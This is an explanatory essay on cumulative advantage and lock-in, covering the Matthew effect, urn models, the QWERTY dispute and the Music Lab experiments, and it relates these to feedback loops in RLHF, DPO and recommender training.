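# Self-reinforcing popularity and what it predicts about AI systems trained on feedback

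## Popularity that feeds on itself, and AI systems trained on feedback

Cumulative advantage is a process in which having more of something, such as customers, citations or prize money, raises the chance of getting still more. Sociologists developed the idea to explain careers in science, and others have since applied it to markets and networks. Similar loops occur in AI systems that learn from people's preferences, clicks or the outputs of earlier models. In all these settings, an early lead may reflect merit, or it may be an accident that later choices made permanent.

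Dutch research grants provide an unusually clean example. The national research council offers recent PhDs a grant of €250,000 and funds every proposal with a review score above a cut-off. Scores near the cut-off differ so little that chance largely decides who wins. In *The Matthew effect in science funding*, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) compared applicants who narrowly won with those who narrowly missed. Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received about €180,000 more in later grants than the narrow losers, not counting the first award. Of the winners, 26% later won a mid-career grant, compared with 10% of the losers. Yet the first grant produced no measurable increase in publications or citations.

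Part of the gap arose because only 40% of losers applied for the mid-career grant, against 59% of winners. Success rates among those who applied work out to roughly 25% and 44%, so reviewers may also have favoured past winners, though people who try again after a loss are a selected group. Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis across fourteen programmes run by six funders and found a much smaller difference near the line, 20% against 18%, which could be chance. In their model of all 109,624 applications, earlier winners applied more often but had no reliable advantage in review scores. An accidental lead can therefore grow because winners apply more often, even if it doesn't influence reviewers.

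### From scientific credit to networks

The best-known name for this pattern is the Matthew effect, which the sociologist Robert Merton introduced in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968) and took from the gospel verse in which those who have receive more. He drew on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, who repeatedly said that famous scientists got too much credit for joint papers and for discoveries that lesser-known people had made independently. Merton used "cumulative advantage" for a related process among institutions, in which universities with a record of excellence receive more research money and attract more of the promising students, so the rich get richer "at a rate that makes the poor become relatively poorer". He later wrote that Zuckerman should have been his co-author.

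Merton did not think the effect purely harmful. No scientist can read everything, and a known name is a cue to what deserves attention. If eminent people do publish important work more often, the cue is informative, and a reader who takes extra care over their papers will probably get more out of them. The harm comes when readers judge a paper by its author's name instead of its content. Merton recounts how a committee of the British Association turned down a paper by Lord Rayleigh that had lost its author's name, then found merit in it on learning who wrote it. In *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988), he also described gaps as growing only until countervailing processes dampen them.

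The historian of science Derek de Solla Price gave the idea a mathematical form in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976). He started from the observation that a much-cited paper is more likely than a little-cited one to attract the next citation. In his model, a paper's chance of being cited next is proportional to its citation count, which starts at one because publication counts as the first citation. In the simplest case, the fraction of papers with a count of at least *n* approaches 1/*n*. Half the papers are therefore never cited, while one in a hundred reaches a count of 100 or more, even though no paper in the model is better than any other. Price also derived this result from an urn model, in which each successful draw adds balls of the winning colour, and he credited earlier work by Yule on biological species and by Simon on skewed distributions.

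Network scientists call this rule preferential attachment. In Barabási and Albert's model, from *Emergence of scaling in random networks* (1999), a new node links to an existing node *i* with probability *k*ᵢ/Σ*k*, where *k*ᵢ is the number of links that node already has and Σ*k* is the total over all nodes. An initial difference between two nodes then increases as the network grows. The model reproduces the heavily skewed link counts of many real networks, but such a skew does not prove that preferential attachment produced it, though researchers often treat it as proof. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) notes that random graphs can have the same distribution of links and still differ markedly from the networks that preferential attachment generates.

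### Four claims under one name

DiPrete and Eirich (2006), reviewing the sociological literature, found that "cumulative advantage" had acquired several meanings. People arguing about popularity tend to conflate four claims, any of which can be true while the others are false: that outcomes become more unequal, that they become less predictable, that the process amplifies early noise, and that a bad option stays on top.

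In the independent condition, people choose among several songs without seeing what anyone else chose. A song's quality is its share of those choices. Quality measures appeal, which need not match merit, since independent choosers can share a mistake. Parallel worlds are many separate groups that start from the same position, with members of each group seeing only their own group's past choices.

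Inequality means that a few options get most of the choices, and it can arise without luck. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, note that the best book costs about the same as an average one. If readers agree on which is best, nearly all of them can buy it. Its success would be enormous and the same in every world.

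Unpredictability, the average difference in an option's share between worlds, can rise while inequality falls. Suppose independent choosers always split 70–30 between two songs. If seeing past choices changed the split to 55–45 in half the worlds and 45–55 in the rest, the market would be more equal but less predictable.

Amplification of noise means that a small chance difference grows over time. The Dutch grants fit this description, since the gap between narrow winners and narrow losers grew from about €40,000 after four years to €180,000 after eight. But amplification can be temporary. If popularity moves back towards quality as choices accumulate, which is called self-correction, the worlds may end up alike even if they differed widely at first. Outcomes can also be unpredictable without amplification, because ten people choosing alone will rarely divide in the same way as ten others.

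The remaining claim, that a bad option can stay on top, matters most in practice. Lock-in is a state in which an early lead sustains itself even though another option would win under independent choice. If two songs are equally good, different ones can win in different worlds without any lock-in, because neither is the wrong winner. An inferior option can also win predictably in every world if the same push favours it at each start. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a misplaced reward made the company's models mention goblins increasingly often. A rerun with the same reward would probably have produced the same habit.

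Lock-in is less likely when the quality gap is larger. *Observational Learning and Demand for Search Goods* models buyers who see what earlier buyers did before deciding whether to inspect a product themselves. Buyers either learn that a good product is good or almost entirely stop looking at it, and the second outcome is less likely the better the product is. Van de Rijt observes in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (2019) that likes, bestseller lists and election polls can all show an inferior option ahead by accident. Such a lead can cause lock-in only if it persists after people try the option and dislike it.

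### Why one history cannot separate luck from quality

Eight publishers rejected the first Harry Potter book before it sold millions of copies. Salganik and Watts imagine telling a devoted fan that the book could as easily have flopped. The fan replies that it had what readers wanted, whatever publishers thought. Sales figures can't settle the matter, because the total could be the same whether readers strongly preferred the book from the start or barely preferred it and early luck accounted for the rest of its sales.

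Watching the sales grow does not help much either, because a widening lead may come from people following the crowd or from good word of mouth about a good book. Bol and colleagues describe the same difficulty with scientists, whose careers may diverge because early success brings later success or because differences in ability take years to show.

If we could restart history many times from the day Harry Potter was published, we could see whether it succeeded every time because of its qualities or only sometimes, with the help of chance. Salganik and Watts ran a small version of this experiment with an online market of 48 songs by unknown bands. The other method is to find a case where one of two nearly equal people got an advantage by chance, as with the Dutch cut-off, but the result then applies only to people close to the cut-off. Developers of large AI models have the same problem as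 the fan, because a full training run is expensive and they seldom repeat one just to see whether a habit comes back.

### How AI systems learn from feedback

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and therefore to each possible response. These probabilities are called its policy. The model answers a question by drawing a response at random according to these probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. A response drawn during training is called a rollout.

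Preference training moves a model towards responses that a person or an automated judge rates as better. Its classic form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers usually start with a model that has already learned to imitate example answers, sample two or more responses to the same prompt, and ask a person which is better. People find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Some rating forms use a five- or eight-point scale, but training commonly keeps only which response won and which lost. Users also provide judgements when they press a thumbs-up button or choose between two versions of a reply.

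Developers then fit a reward model, a second model that scores each response. They adjust it until preferred responses tend to score higher than rejected ones. A wider gap between two scores means a more confident prediction of which response a person would choose. The policy then produces new rollouts, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely. This cycle repeats many times.

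People can only compare the responses a model produces. Lambert stresses that the chosen answer is often just better than the alternatives shown, and that all the answers may be wrong. He adds that comparisons work best when the responses come from the model in training or a close relative of it. Raters will therefore often see a habit that is already common and may never see a rare one. In a song market, download counts can also sway listeners' opinions, but a rater comparing two responses normally doesn't know how likely the model was to produce each one. Probability affects which responses raters see but not how they judge them, so a rare but better response can still overtake a common one if the model samples it.

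A policy trained only to maximise the reward model's score may drift into odd text that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the earlier model, called the reference model, and penalise the policy for moving away from it. This KL (Kullback-Leibler) penalty is the logarithm of how many times likelier each response is than under the reference model, averaged over the responses the policy now gives. The penalty restrains runaway growth, but it pulls the policy towards the earlier model whether or not that model's responses were good. At the optimal trade-off between reward and penalty, two responses with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had in the reference model. An arbitrary habit from the reference model that doesn't affect the reward therefore stays as common, relative to equally rewarded alternatives, as it was at the start.

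Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. It takes stored pairs of preferred and rejected responses and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measuring both changes against the reference model. If the pairs come from an older model, that model's habits determine which responses the new model learns from.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is simpler still, the model learns to imitate example responses. Early training pipelines relied on answers that people had written carefully. When the examples come from another model, the student reproduces that model's habits roughly as often as they appear in the examples. Faithful copying doesn't make a common habit more common, but a filter that happens to favour the habit does.

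A recommender displays a list, records what users click, and learns from those clicks what to display next. This makes it a recommendation-coupled model, one that trains on behaviour its own recommendations helped to produce. Clicks are a poor record of taste because they depend so much on an item's position in the list. *It's Good to Be First* (Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues, 2017) studied a weekly email that lists new economics papers in an effectively random order. The paper at the top got about a third more views and 27% more citations. The study measured the effect of a single listing and did not measure whether the advantage compounded, but a recommender that treated those extra views as evidence of preference would put the same paper first again.

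The loops below differ in what stands in for the popularity count, and in how much independent judgement survives in the next choice.

| Loop | What plays the part of the popularity count | Who chooses next | What could pull the process back towards quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human markets and citations | Visible sales, downloads or citations | The next buyer, listener or author | The chooser's own experience of the option |
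| Reinforcement learning within one run | The policy's current probability for a response | The policy draws rollouts; the reward decides which gain | An accurate reward and enough sampling of rare responses |
| Training one model on another's responses | How often a behaviour appears in the earlier model's responses | The next model, along with whoever ranks or filters its examples | Fresh human examples and comparisons with outside alternatives |
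| Recommenders trained on clicks | Past clicks, which determine what users see | The next user, from the displayed list | Some random display and a correction for position |
| Users' beliefs and ratings | How familiar an answer has become | Users whose views the model has already influenced | Raters without that exposure, and facts they can check |
| AI agents that see one another's choices | The visible tally of other agents' choices | The next agent | Private evidence, and some agents that choose without the tally |

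## How early luck becomes permanent: urn models and the lock-in condition

The simplest model of self-reinforcing popularity is the Pólya urn, which George Pólya and Florian Eggenberger described in 1923. The urn starts with one red and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. If the balls stand for past choices, each new chooser copies one of them at random.

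Neither colour is better. The chance of drawing red twice at the start is 1/2 × 2/3, or one third. Two blues are just as likely, which leaves one third for one of each. After 100 draws, every number of reds from 0 to 100 is likewise equally likely. This happens because the order of the draws doesn't affect their probability. Red, red, blue has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, and blue, red, red has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, both of which equal 1/12.

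Pólya proved in 1931 that the share of red balls always settles down, and that it is equally likely to settle at any value from 0 to 1 (Arthur, Ermoliev and Kaniovski, 1987, *Non-Linear Urn Processes*). It settles because each new ball matters less as the urn fills. If 70 of the first 100 balls are red, the final share will be within about nine points of 70% in 95% of cases. On average the share moves neither towards one half nor away from it, so the urn preserves early luck without magnifying it. As the urn grows from 100 balls to 1,000, red's lead grows from 40 balls to about 400, but its share stays near 70%.

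The same sequences of draws can arise without any copying. Suppose red's appeal is a number drawn at random between 0 and 1, and each person then independently picks red with that probability. Franchini (2025), in *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth*, notes that this process gives every sequence exactly the same probability as the urn does. The urn is therefore an exact version of the Harry Potter problem, since no one can tell from a single history, however long, whether red won through luck or appeal.

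### What a stock of independent choices buys

An urn that starts with *a* red and *b* blue balls has a long-run red share that follows the Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution. Its mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*), the starting share, and its variance is *ab*/[(*a* + *b*)²(*a* + *b* + 1)]. A larger starting stock makes the outcome much more predictable:

| Starting balls | Standard deviation of the final red share | Average difference between two parallel worlds |
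|---|---|---|
| 1 red, 1 blue | 0.29 | 33 percentage points |
| 10 red, 10 blue | 0.11 | 12 points |
| 100 red, 100 blue | 0.035 | 4 points |

A market could build such a stock by hiding the popularity counts from its first 200 customers. Even if the options were equally good, those customers would rarely split exactly 100–100. Allowing for that raises the standard deviation from 0.035 to about 0.05, still much less than 0.29. If 70% of people really preferred red, the stock would also start the urn near 70% red.

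But later customers in this model add no judgement of their own, so if the first 200 happen to favour the worse option, nothing corrects the mistake. Correcting it would require people who respond to something besides the count.

### Response curves

A response curve *f*(*x*) gives the probability that the next chooser picks an option whose share of past choices is *x*. In the Pólya urn, *f*(*x*) = *x*. Arthur and colleagues studied urns with other curves.

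Suppose an option has a share *x* of *n* past choices, and the next chooser picks it with probability *f*(*x*). Its share becomes (*nx* + 1)/(*n* + 1) if the chooser picks it and *nx*/(*n* + 1) otherwise, so the average change is [*f*(*x*) − *x*]/(*n* + 1). The share therefore tends to rise where the graph of *f* lies above the diagonal *f*(*x*) = *x* and to fall where it lies below.

The share can come to rest only where the curve meets the diagonal. If the curve crosses from above to below, the resting point is stable, because a share that is slightly too low tends to rise and one that is slightly too high tends to fall. If it crosses from below to above, small deviations grow. When a curve has several stable points, early luck decides which one a given world reaches. (A reinforcement learning policy has a similar loop in its own probabilities, but its updates need not shrink as training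 goes on.)

The steepness of the curve makes a large difference even when two options are equally good:

| Feedback | Example | Chance of the next choice when the share is 60% | Long-run share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | *f*(*x*) = 0.25 + 0.5*x* | 55% | 50% in every world |
| Proportional | *f*(*x*) = *x* | 60% | Any value, depending on early luck |
| Stronger than proportional | *f*(*x*) = 3*x*² − 2*x*³ | 65% | 0% or 100% |

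The last curve describes newcomers who each ask three random earlier choosers and follow the majority. Franchini shows that the share returns to 50% if newcomers instead go against the majority more than one time in six. If they go against it less often than that, one option ends up ahead for good, so a small increase in conformity can make the effect of early choices permanent. For example, if newcomers go against the majority 10% of the time, the market settles at about 85–15 in favour of whichever option got the early lead.

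### When an inferior option can stay ahead

In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, van de Rijt argues that a worse option can keep an accidental lead over a better one only if, at some share of past choices above one half, the next person picks it with a probability at least equal to that share. Popularity must sway people strongly enough that, for example, the worse option gets at least 80% of new choices when it has 80% of past ones.

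In his example, only 15% of people would choose option A over option B if they chose independently, but by chance 95% of the early choosers pick A. The next group sees this and picks A 55% of the time, halfway between 15% and 95%. That is nearly four times A's independent share but far below 95%, so A's lead shrinks. If the two groups are the same size, A's overall share is now 75%. By the same halfway rule, the third group picks A 45% of the time, and A's overall share falls to 65%. Most new choosers now pick B, but A keeps its overall majority until the seventh group has chosen, so a running total can show an option in the lead long after most new choosers have stopped picking it.

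In *The marginal majority effect*, Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2024) give the exact condition for two options. They assume that the response curve never falls as the share rises, along with some mild technical conditions. The inferior option then has some chance of keeping a majority forever if and only if the curve rises above the diagonal somewhere to the right of 50%. That chance may be small, since the option must first get a large enough lead by luck. The curve averages over the whole population, so it can meet the condition even if many people ignore popularity.

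A single point on the curve cannot rule out lock-in. In the example, a 55% response to a 95% share shows that the lead will shrink at first, but it might stop shrinking at 60% if the curve crosses the diagonal there. Van de Rijt's halfway rule excludes this because it fixes the response at every share. He also assumes that people can still find the unpopular option and that its unpopularity doesn't make it less valuable. The first assumption would fail if shelf space were limited, and the second would fail for a messaging app, which is less useful when few people use it.

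### Correction that comes too late

The halfway rule belongs to a family of response curves that shows how long correction takes:

*f*(*x*) = (1 − *w*)*q* + *wx*

Here *q* is the option's quality and *w* is the weight on popularity. The same curve results if a fraction *w* of people copy a random earlier choice and the rest choose independently. In Van de Rijt's example, *q* = 15% and *w* = 0.5.

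For any *w* below 1, the curve crosses the diagonal only once, at *x* = *q*, and the crossing is stable. Lock-in is therefore impossible even if 99% of people copy, but correction can be slow. The average change per choice is (1 − *w*)(*q* − *x*)/(*n* + 1), so the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*¹⁻ʷ, the rate that Franchini gives for straight-line response curves. To halve the error, the total number of choices must grow by a factor of 2 raised to the power 1/(1 − *w*). That factor is 4 at *w* = 0.5, 32 at *w* = 0.8 and about 1,000 at *w* = 0.9. Correction slows because most new choosers repeat the existing split and each new choice is a smaller part of the total.

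Suppose that A, with a quality of 15%, gets 95 of the first 100 choices. On average, it loses its overall majority after about 520 choices at *w* = 0.5 and after about 390,000 at *w* = 0.9. If the market closed after 10,000 choices, A would have about 23% of them in the first case and about 65% in the second. Even in the second case A would not have locked in, though someone who looked only at the final count could easily conclude that it had. Comparing new choices with the running total shows that its lead would still be shrinking, because people would be picking A about 60% of the time at that point, which is less than its 65% share.

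A weight of one half is also a threshold for chance variation. In *Limit Theorems for Proportions of Balls in a Generalized Urn Scheme* (1987), Arthur, Ermoliev and Kaniovski showed that random deviations from the resting point shrink at the usual statistical rate, 1/√*n*, if the slope of the response curve there is below one half. When the response curve is a straight line, its slope is the weight *w*. If *w* is above one half, the effect of an early accident fades more slowly than 1/√*n*, and parallel worlds keep differing for much longer than independent samples of the same size would.

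Whether slow correction is good enough depends on how long the market lasts and what people do in the meantime. If a song drops out of the charts after 10,000 downloads, it matters little in practice that the better song would eventually have overtaken it.

### A jump at the halfway mark

A rise in an option's popularity from 49% to 51% may sway people more than any other two-point rise, because someone who is unsure may simply pick whichever option is ahead, even slightly. Straight-line response curves don't capture this difference. Gelastopoulos and colleagues call the resulting jump in the response curve at 50% the marginal majority effect, and show that it can cause lock-in even when popularity has little influence otherwise.

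Let *d* be the quality gap, the difference between the two options' chances when they are equally popular, and let *M* be the size of the jump. Suppose that A gets 46% of choices in a tie and B gets 54%, so *d* is 8 points, and that *M* is 20 points whatever the size of the lead. People then pick A 36% of the time when it is behind and 56% of the time when it is ahead. If A reaches 51% by luck, each new chooser has a 56% chance of picking it, so its share rises towards 56% and stays there. With a jump of only 6 points, A's chance would be 49% even when it was ahead, and it would lose its lead.

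In general, A's chance just above the halfway mark is ½ + (*M* − *d*)/2. This is more than one half exactly when *M* is larger than *d*, and an inferior option can then lock in. The rule is easier to check than the full condition because it needs data only on close contests and on how people choose in a tie. A smooth curve can also lead to lock-in if it rises above the diagonal at some higher share, but in the three experiments that Gelastopoulos and colleagues reanalysed, lock-in was rare when the jump was smaller than the quality gap.

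With the smooth S-shaped curve that researchers often use and a 20-point quality gap, lock-in requires very strong influence and leaves one option with nearly all the choices. With a jump, the worse option can keep a 56–44 lead indefinitely. A lead can also shrink without disappearing. In the example with the 20-point jump, if A started with 95% of choices, its share would fall for a long time and then stop at 56%.

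The way a site displays popularity can create the jump. When people see exact counts, a lead influences them less as it shrinks. A label that shows only which option is ahead looks the same at 51% as at 95%, so it keeps its full influence until another option takes the lead. Lists sorted by popularity create a similar jump each time one item overtakes another. The mathematics is less complete when there are many options, because no general theory yet covers both jumps and gradual influence.

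### Competing technologies

In the examples so far, popularity has changed what people choose but not how useful it is to them. A technology, however, often becomes more useful as more people adopt it. *Path Dependence*, an economic history article, points out that a railway gains more from a track gauge that connecting railways also use. The economist W. Brian Arthur modeled markets for such technologies in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), and published a later version as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

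Suppose two technologies, A and B, compete for buyers of two types, who arrive in random order and in equal numbers. One type naturally values A at 10 units more than B, and the other values B at 10 units more than A. Each purchase of a technology adds 1 unit to its value for all later buyers, for example because engineers learn from its use.

While neither technology is more than 10 purchases ahead, everyone buys their favourite, and the lead moves up or down by one at random. Once A is 11 ahead, even people who naturally prefer B are better off buying A, so everyone buys A from then on and its advantage grows with each sale. One of the two technologies takes over in this way after about 120 purchases on average, and each is equally likely to win.

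In the Pólya urn, starting with 100 balls of each colour keeps the final share close to one half. In Arthur's model, however, starting with 100 users of each technology does not prevent lock-in, because buyers respond to the difference in numbers rather than the share. Random arrivals will eventually produce a lead of 11 whatever the starting total. The market stays balanced if popularity makes a technology less attractive, as when power companies run out of good sites for dams. The two technologies can also coexist if the benefits of additional users eventually level off.

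The winning technology need not be the one that would have served people best, even though nobody in the model makes a mistake. Suppose that all buyers are alike, that A starts with a value of 10 and gains 1 per purchase, and that B starts at 8 and gains 3. The first buyer chooses A, which makes A still better for the second, so every later buyer chooses A too. After ten purchases A is worth 20, whereas B would have been worth 38 after ten purchases. Luck plays no part, so A would win in every parallel world. The independent condition would not reveal the loss either, since everyone choosing alone at the start would pick A, and the loss appears only when A is compared with what B could have become.

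Arthur concluded that a small subsidy cannot revive the losing technology once the gap in value has opened. A large enough subsidy can, but it may drive out the previous winner.

### The QWERTY dispute

The typewriter keyboard became the best-known example of this theory. Arthur recounts that Christopher Sholes designed the QWERTY layout in 1873 so that the typebars for most words would come up from different directions, which kept his machine from jamming. Employers then bought QWERTY machines, typists learned to use them, and makers of other layouts went out of business. Arthur called the layout "manifestly inefficient" for modern touch-typing and cited a report that the Dvorak keyboard of 1932 was 35% faster.

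The economic historian Paul David gave a fuller account of how the QWERTY keyboard became locked in in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). Typists wanted to learn the layout that employers had, and employers wanted machines that typists could already use, so an early lead reinforced itself. Retraining typists was costly, but David cited US Navy experiments in which faster typing on Dvorak keyboards repaid that cost within ten days of full-time work.

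Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the evidence in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found the Navy study poorly designed and noted that it may have involved August Dvorak, who had a financial interest in his keyboard. A US government test in 1956 had found that retraining typists on Dvorak was not worthwhile. They also argued that QWERTY had faced real competition from other layouts early on, including in public typing contests.

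The two sides disagree mainly about whether Dvorak is enough better to matter, and the sceptics have the stronger case there. They disagree much less about whether typists and employers had reason to follow one another. IIASA, the research institute that issued Arthur's working paper, still presents QWERTY's inefficiency as a fact. But if the two layouts are about equally good, QWERTY's dominance may be an accident of history without being a case of lock-in.

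## Experiments that reran history: the Music Lab and field trials

Between October 2004 and March 2005, Salganik, Dodds and Watts, three researchers at Columbia University, ran several versions of the same small music market with real listeners. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006) describes the website they built for this, the Music Lab, where 14,341 visitors could hear 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Most visitors came from a site popular with American teenagers, and none of them knew that there was more than one version of the market.

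The researchers ran two experiments, one after the other. In each, about a fifth of the visitors entered the independent condition and saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest also saw how many earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The site divided this group at random among eight parallel influence worlds, which all started with zero downloads. Each world had about 700 visitors, and the independent condition had about 1,400.

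Visitors clicked on a song to hear it, rated it from one to five stars, and only then could download it. Each visitor could add at most one to a song's download count. The songs had to be new to everyone, so the researchers left out bands that toured widely or had busy web pages. A college radio DJ and a music editor recognised none of the remaining bands. When the researchers asked visitors about three similar real bands and an invented one, 14% claimed to have heard of the invented band, a higher share than for two of the real bands.

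### Measuring inequality and unpredictability

The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which economists often use for incomes. It compares every song with every song, itself included, averages the differences in their shares of downloads, and divides by twice the average share. With *S* songs, shares *m*ᵢ and an average share *m̄*, the formula is

*G* = (1/*S*²) Σᵢ Σⱼ |*m*ᵢ − *m*ⱼ| / (2*m̄*)

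It is 0 when all songs have equal shares and close to 1 when one song out of many has all the downloads.

For unpredictability, *U*, they took each song's difference in share between every pair of worlds, averaged over the pairs, and then averaged over the songs. A market with four songs and three worlds shows how the two measures differ:

| | Song A | Song B | Song C | Song D | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
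| World 1 | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0.25 |
| World 2 | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 0.25 |
| World 3 | 70% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.45 |

In World 1, the average difference over all 16 comparisons is 12.5 points. Twice the average share is 50 points, so the Gini coefficient is 0.25. World 2 has the same coefficient even though the order of the songs is reversed. Song A's share differs by 30, 30 and 60 points between the three pairs of worlds, an average of 40. The averages for B, C and D are about 13, 13 and 20 points, which makes *U* about 22 points, or 0.22. If all three worlds had matched World 3, inequality would have been higher and *U* would have been zero.

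In the real experiment an average song had only 2% of the downloads, so *U* was much smaller than in this example and is hard to interpret without a comparison. To get one, the researchers randomly split the 1,400 people in the independent condition into two halves, measured how much the halves differed, and repeated this 1,000 times. Popularity made the market less predictable only if the influence worlds differed from each other by more than these halves did.

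### What the first two experiments found

In experiment 1, the songs appeared in a grid, in a different random arrangement for each visitor. In experiment 2 they appeared in a single column, which the site sorted by downloads in the influence worlds and shuffled in the independent condition. Salganik and Watts give the resulting figures:

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors | 7,149 | 7,192 |
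| Display in the influence worlds | Random grid with counts | Ranked list with counts |
| Gini, independent condition | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Gini, eight influence worlds | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |
| Chance that a visitor heard the current top song | About 20% | Almost 50% |
| Chance that a visitor heard a mid-ranked song | About 7% | About 5% |

All sixteen influence worlds were more unequal than the independent condition of the same experiment. Even the least unequal influence world in experiment 2 was more unequal than any in experiment 1. Salganik and Watts compare the difference between the two experiments to the difference in income inequality between France and Nigeria.

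Unpredictability was also higher with influence than without it in both experiments, by more than chance could easily explain. It was about 50% higher in experiment 2 than in experiment 1, but a gap that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The evidence that visible popularity makes success less predictable is therefore stronger than the evidence that a stronger signal increases this effect.

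Salganik and colleagues found that quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. One song came first in one world and 40th in another, as Salganik recalled in Princeton University's *Web of possibilities* (2008). The best songs varied most in their share of downloads, because a hit could be modest or huge, while middling songs varied most in rank.

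Influence enlarged real differences as well as accidental ones. Among the best songs, a small advantage in quality went with a much larger advantage in average success, especially in experiment 2. Averaging over the eight worlds also removed much of the luck. The songs' average ranks in the two experiments had a correlation of 0.93, even though a song's success in any one world was hard to predict.

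Salganik and Watts worked out how much testing the songs on independent listeners beforehand would have helped a record company predict their success. They added up the errors in the predicted shares of all 48 songs, giving a total between 0 and 2. Guessing that every song would get an equal share in an influence world of experiment 2 would have produced a total error of 0.77. Knowing the songs' shares in the independent condition would have reduced that error by only 16%, to 0.65.

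That figure overstates the effect of luck. Each world in experiment 2 had only about 1,000 downloads, spread over 48 songs, so sampling error alone would have produced a total of roughly 0.2 even if nobody had seen the counts. Influence also widened the gap between the top songs and the rest in every world, and a forecaster who expected this could have allowed for it.

### Popularity or position?

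Experiment 2 made the counts more noticeable, but it also changed the order of the songs. The most popular song was at the top of a column of 48, where visitors would see it first, so it could gain listeners even among people who ignored the counts. No group saw a ranked list without counts or a shuffled column with counts. The experiments therefore can't show how much of the increase in inequality came from knowing what others chose rather than from the layout.

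The layout may have influenced which songs people chose. In experiment 2, visitors were slightly more likely to listen to the least popular songs than to those a little higher on the list. They may have enjoyed going against the crowd, but Salganik and Watts point out that items at the ends of a list can attract attention simply because of their position, as happens with names on a ballot.

The share of participants who were women and girls also rose, from 36% in experiment 1 to 74% in experiment 2, because the researchers recruited from different parts of the same teen website. They randomly assigned visitors to worlds within each experiment, but not to the experiments themselves. The high correlation in average ranks suggests that the two groups had similar tastes, so the difference in visitors is probably a smaller problem than the change in position.

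In *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the data by separating the decision to listen from the decision to download. They concluded that popularity affected only the decision to listen, partly through a song's place on the page. The raw totals from experiment 2 fit this reading fairly well, since visitors downloaded 40% of the songs they heard in the influence worlds and 38% in the independent condition.

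If Krumme and colleagues are right, other people's choices determined which songs people heard, but people then judged those songs for themselves. A bad song at the top would get many listeners but disappoint most of them, which limits how long its lead can last. People who never open a good song at number 30 can't discover that they like it, so the order of the list is an obvious thing for a designer to change.

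### Seven hundred visitors and the long run

Inequality and unpredictability had both levelled off by the time the last visitors arrived. The researchers took this to mean that a longer experiment would have given much the same results. The levelling off is weak evidence for that, because correction can be too slow to show up within 700 visitors when popularity strongly influences choices. The median visitor listened to one song and downloaded none, so even the leading songs had fairly small totals.

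The effect of one early accident did fade. In the first world of experiment 1, the seventh visitor downloaded almost every song on the site, which made the songs' shares of downloads nearly equal. Inequality then rose gradually to 0.33, in the middle of the range for the other worlds. But because this accident favoured all the songs about equally, it doesn't show that an early lead for one song would also have faded.

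The experiment probably understated influence in some respects. Visitors who talked to friends in another world would have made the worlds more alike, although the researchers discarded data wherever they suspected this. The experiment had no advertising, no radio and no way to share songs with friends, and Salganik and colleagues expected influence to be much stronger in real markets. But real markets also run longer and give people more chances to change their minds, so the net difference could go either way.

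### Different listeners, different hits

In March 2005, the team emailed 13,546 people who had taken part in an unrelated web study. This brought 2,930 visitors to a third experiment, which used the ranked list again but had only two influence worlds besides the independent condition. The new visitors were older, more often male and more international. They listened to twice as many songs as the teenagers had and rated them lower, averaging 2.6 stars instead of 3.3.

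Salganik and Watts found that inequality in the influence worlds was close to its level in experiment 2, and that influence again made success less predictable. However, different songs became hits. The acoustic ballad "Life's Mystery" had finished in the bottom half in six of the eight worlds of experiment 2, but came fifth and sixth with the new audience. The correlation between the songs' average ranks in experiments 2 and 3 was only 0.52.

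Unpredictability seemed to be lower than in experiment 2. Salganik and Watts suspect that people who sampled more songs were less likely to overlook good ones, which fits Krumme and colleagues' account. Knowing the independent shares also reduced a forecaster's prediction error more, by 38% instead of 16%. But there were only two influence worlds, so the measure of unpredictability rests on a single comparison, and another pair might have given a quite different result.

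Success in an influence world with one audience was almost useless for predicting success in an influence world with the other. Using the results of one in experiment 3 to predict one in experiment 2 would have reduced the error by 2% compared with assuming equal shares. In the opposite direction, the error would have been 3% larger. A test on independent listeners, even from the wrong audience, was more informative than the results of an influence world with that audience.

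### Turning the chart upside down

In these three experiments, songs took an early lead through real downloads, and good songs were more likely to do so. Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, deliberately gave bad songs the lead. In a market with 12,207 participants, they first let true download counts build up. They then reversed the chart, giving the least popular song the count of the most popular, the second least popular the count of the second most popular, and so on. After that, the site added real downloads to the false counts, while visitors to a parallel world continued to see the true ones.

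Most songs that the researchers had moved up attracted more downloads than they otherwise would have, and most that they had moved down attracted fewer. But the very best songs recovered their popularity in the long run, so the market as a whole did not settle into the reversed order.

This is roughly what we would expect if correction depends on how much the songs differ in quality. Middling songs differ little in appeal, so a visitor who tries one from the top of the list has no strong reason to prefer another. The best songs stood out enough that people who found them near the bottom still downloaded them.

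Even where the reversal did not last, it made popularity a poorer guide to quality. Visitors also downloaded fewer songs overall, probably because many of them started at the top, heard weak songs, lost interest and left before the better songs regained their rank.

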